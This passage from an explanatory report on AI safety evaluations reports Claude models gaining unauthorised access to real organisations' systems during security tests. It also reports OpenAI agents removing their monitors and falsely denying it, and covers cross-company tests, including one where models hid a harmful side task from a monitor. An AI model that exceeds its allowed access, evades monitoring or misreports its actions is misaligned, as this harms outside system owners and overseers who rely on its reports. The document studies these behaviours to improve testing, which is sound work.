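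Anthropic's reports from the same year add a fourth explanation, the test set-up. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A later review found a fourth case. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. An agent that attacks a real system while believing it is simulated may not attack one it knows is real.

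All four cases occurred in tests built by one outside partner, and a single mistake in that partner's set-up could have made all of them possible, so they are weak evidence of a general tendency. The relevant rate is how often agents attack outside systems when they have an accidental connection to them. The agent probably had no such connection in most of the 481 million transcripts, so finding four cases does not show that the behaviour is rare.

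Experiments could separate OpenAI's three explanations, because each predicts a different response when researchers change the task:

| Change to the task | Over-persistence | Instructions read as permission | Tendency to evade monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can finish without touching the monitor | Far fewer removals | Little change | Little change |
| The instructions say that the monitor must stay | Removals continue if it blocks the task | Removals stop | Removals continue, with other justifications |
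| An ordinary component takes the monitor's place | Little change | Little change | Far fewer removals |

Researchers could test Anthropic's explanation by truthfully telling agents that a system is real, with its owner's consent, and seeing whether they still attack it. To investigate the false denial, they could compare how often agents misreport removing monitors and removing ordinary components. If agents misreport both equally often, the denial probably reflects general inaccuracy. If they misreport only the removal of monitors, that supports the evasion explanation. All these experiments depend on the agent not recognising the test.

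OpenAI said that it was developing tests for such a tendency and had no satisfying explanation yet. Each company investigated its own agents, and neither report combines its explanations with the other company's. OpenAI is making monitoring harder to disable. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company now runs a program that blocks an agent's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. Both measures could prevent harm whichever explanation is right, as could repairing the monitor in the invented three-team example.

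### Two developers test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) published its own the same day.

Both companies judged GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 generally easier to misuse than OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They used different questions and graders, so their agreement is better evidence than two runs of the same test would be.

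Finer comparisons between models depended on the software used to test them. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in software built for Claude, which passed commands as plain text instead of through OpenAI's usual mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of all transcripts, which Bowman and colleagues blame on the software. In another test, models had to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Claude models succeeded much more often, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to software that discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. The raw scores are therefore a poor measure of the models' willingness or ability to deceive.

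Even one company's results could differ depending on the audit method. In Anthropic's main audit, a Claude-based agent explored situations that the researchers had suggested, and o3 often did as well as or better than Claude. In a second audit, another Claude-based agent chose its own line of questioning, and o3 showed no advantage over the Claude 4 models.

Grading caused similar trouble for OpenAI. It tested whether the models would answer 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, and an automated grader scored the replies. Claude models appeared somewhat weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting these prompts. OpenAI read a large selection of the failures and concluded that most of the apparent gap came from grading errors. Claude often declined by steering the conversation towards something harmless, which the grader recognised less reliably than a blunt refusal.

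### Joint tests by national institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes, a group of government bodies that test AI, has published three joint testing exercises. The third, in July 2025, was the largest. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an attempt to improve testing methods rather than to rate models, which makes it unusually informative about what affects the results.

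One part of the exercise tested two models, E and F, on two sets of hacking challenges, Cybench and Intercode. Another tested in nine languages whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information.

| What changed | Effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Hacking benchmark, from Intercode to Cybench | Success fell from 67.5% to 10.5% for Model E and from 56.5% to 8.2% for Model F |
| Wording of the agent's prompt | Success on Intercode fell by about 1 to 6 percentage points, with no significant effect overall |
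| Removal of one tool | No significant effect overall |
| Temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39%, while Model F's changed little |
| Limit on the amount of text an agent could process, doubled | Almost no change |
| AI grader compared with human grader, on fraud and leaks | They disagreed on 15–41% of tasks, depending on the language and the AI grader |

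(The summary of findings by Seah and colleagues names Model F as the one sensitive to temperature, but their detailed analysis and charts point to Model E.)

The choice of benchmark mattered far more than anything else in the hacking tests. Two teams could therefore test the same model competently and report success rates of 10% and 70% because they chose different challenges. Prompts and tools had small effects, but the tests may have understated them. The researchers removed the agents' direct access to a tool but left the underlying program installed, and the agents often worked around the restriction. They also tried only two alternative prompts.

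Faults in the tests also affected the results. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts at Intercode and 13% of Model E's. In one task, the instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. An analyst who used these scores in a causal model would mistake some of the organisers' errors for limits on the AI's abilities.

Graders disagreed enough to affect comparisons between models. On the fraud and leak tests, one model passed about 46% of the time on average and the other about 23%, and this gap is within the range of disagreement between AI and human graders. Some of that disagreement was about what counts as harm. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people usually marked a failure and some AI graders marked a pass. The human graders could see the AI's grades while they worked, so the true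 disagreement may be larger. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) later ran a joint evaluation of leaks during ordinary tasks and also warned that people and automated graders may interpret a task differently.

In the same exercise, one model appeared about 8 percentage points safer in Farsi than in English on the tests of leaked information. The Canadian institute examined the transcripts and found that in Farsi the agent often started on the harmful task but failed to operate the tools, so it was not being more cautious. The institute therefore expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about a different model, Claude, using different tests. Claude resisted some disguised requests in less common languages, apparently because it did not understand them.

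Fewer separate teams produced these results than there were institutes involved. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the role of all ten members in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. In the second exercise, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), Singapore ran all the tests in ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide for graders. There is no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any exercise, although both contributed translation, grading and analysis.

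This arrangement can hide shared mistakes. In the third exercise, the AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the grading tools. But Australia, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran tests or variations of their own, so the exercise was not the work of a single team. Its statistical analysis combined the results of many hacking runs, but nobody combined the institutes' accounts of how the behaviour might lead to harm.

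### What case reports leave out

Incidents become public only if somebody notices them and decides to publish. OpenAI could describe the two agents that weakened their monitoring because it had detected them. An agent that evaded monitoring completely would not appear in any report. The published cases can show that a behaviour is possible and suggest causes for it, but they cannot show how common it is or whether undetected cases have the same causes.

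Developers also control much of the evidence. Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview, and only OpenAI had full records of its agents' work. In the 2025 exchange, each company relaxed some safety filters for the other and shared its results before publication. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the biology trial and commented on its design but had no authority over it. These connections are a reason to treat the findings with caution, but not to dismiss them. For example, OpenAI's researchers corrected the grading of Claude, which removed an apparent advantage for their own models.

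Most of the reports also cover only the early steps towards harm. Bowman and colleagues and OpenAI both say they studied what the models might attempt, not how likely such attempts would be to happen or succeed in the real world. The biology trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Epoch AI measured hacking skills rather than attacks. Anyone merging these findings into a causal model would have to add the later steps, and the result would depend heavily on those additions.

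Anthropic has published one partial exception. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR, so readers can see how others judged the argument. But the reviewers were responding to an argument Anthropic had already made, so their reviews do not show whether they would have identified the same pathways to harm themselves.
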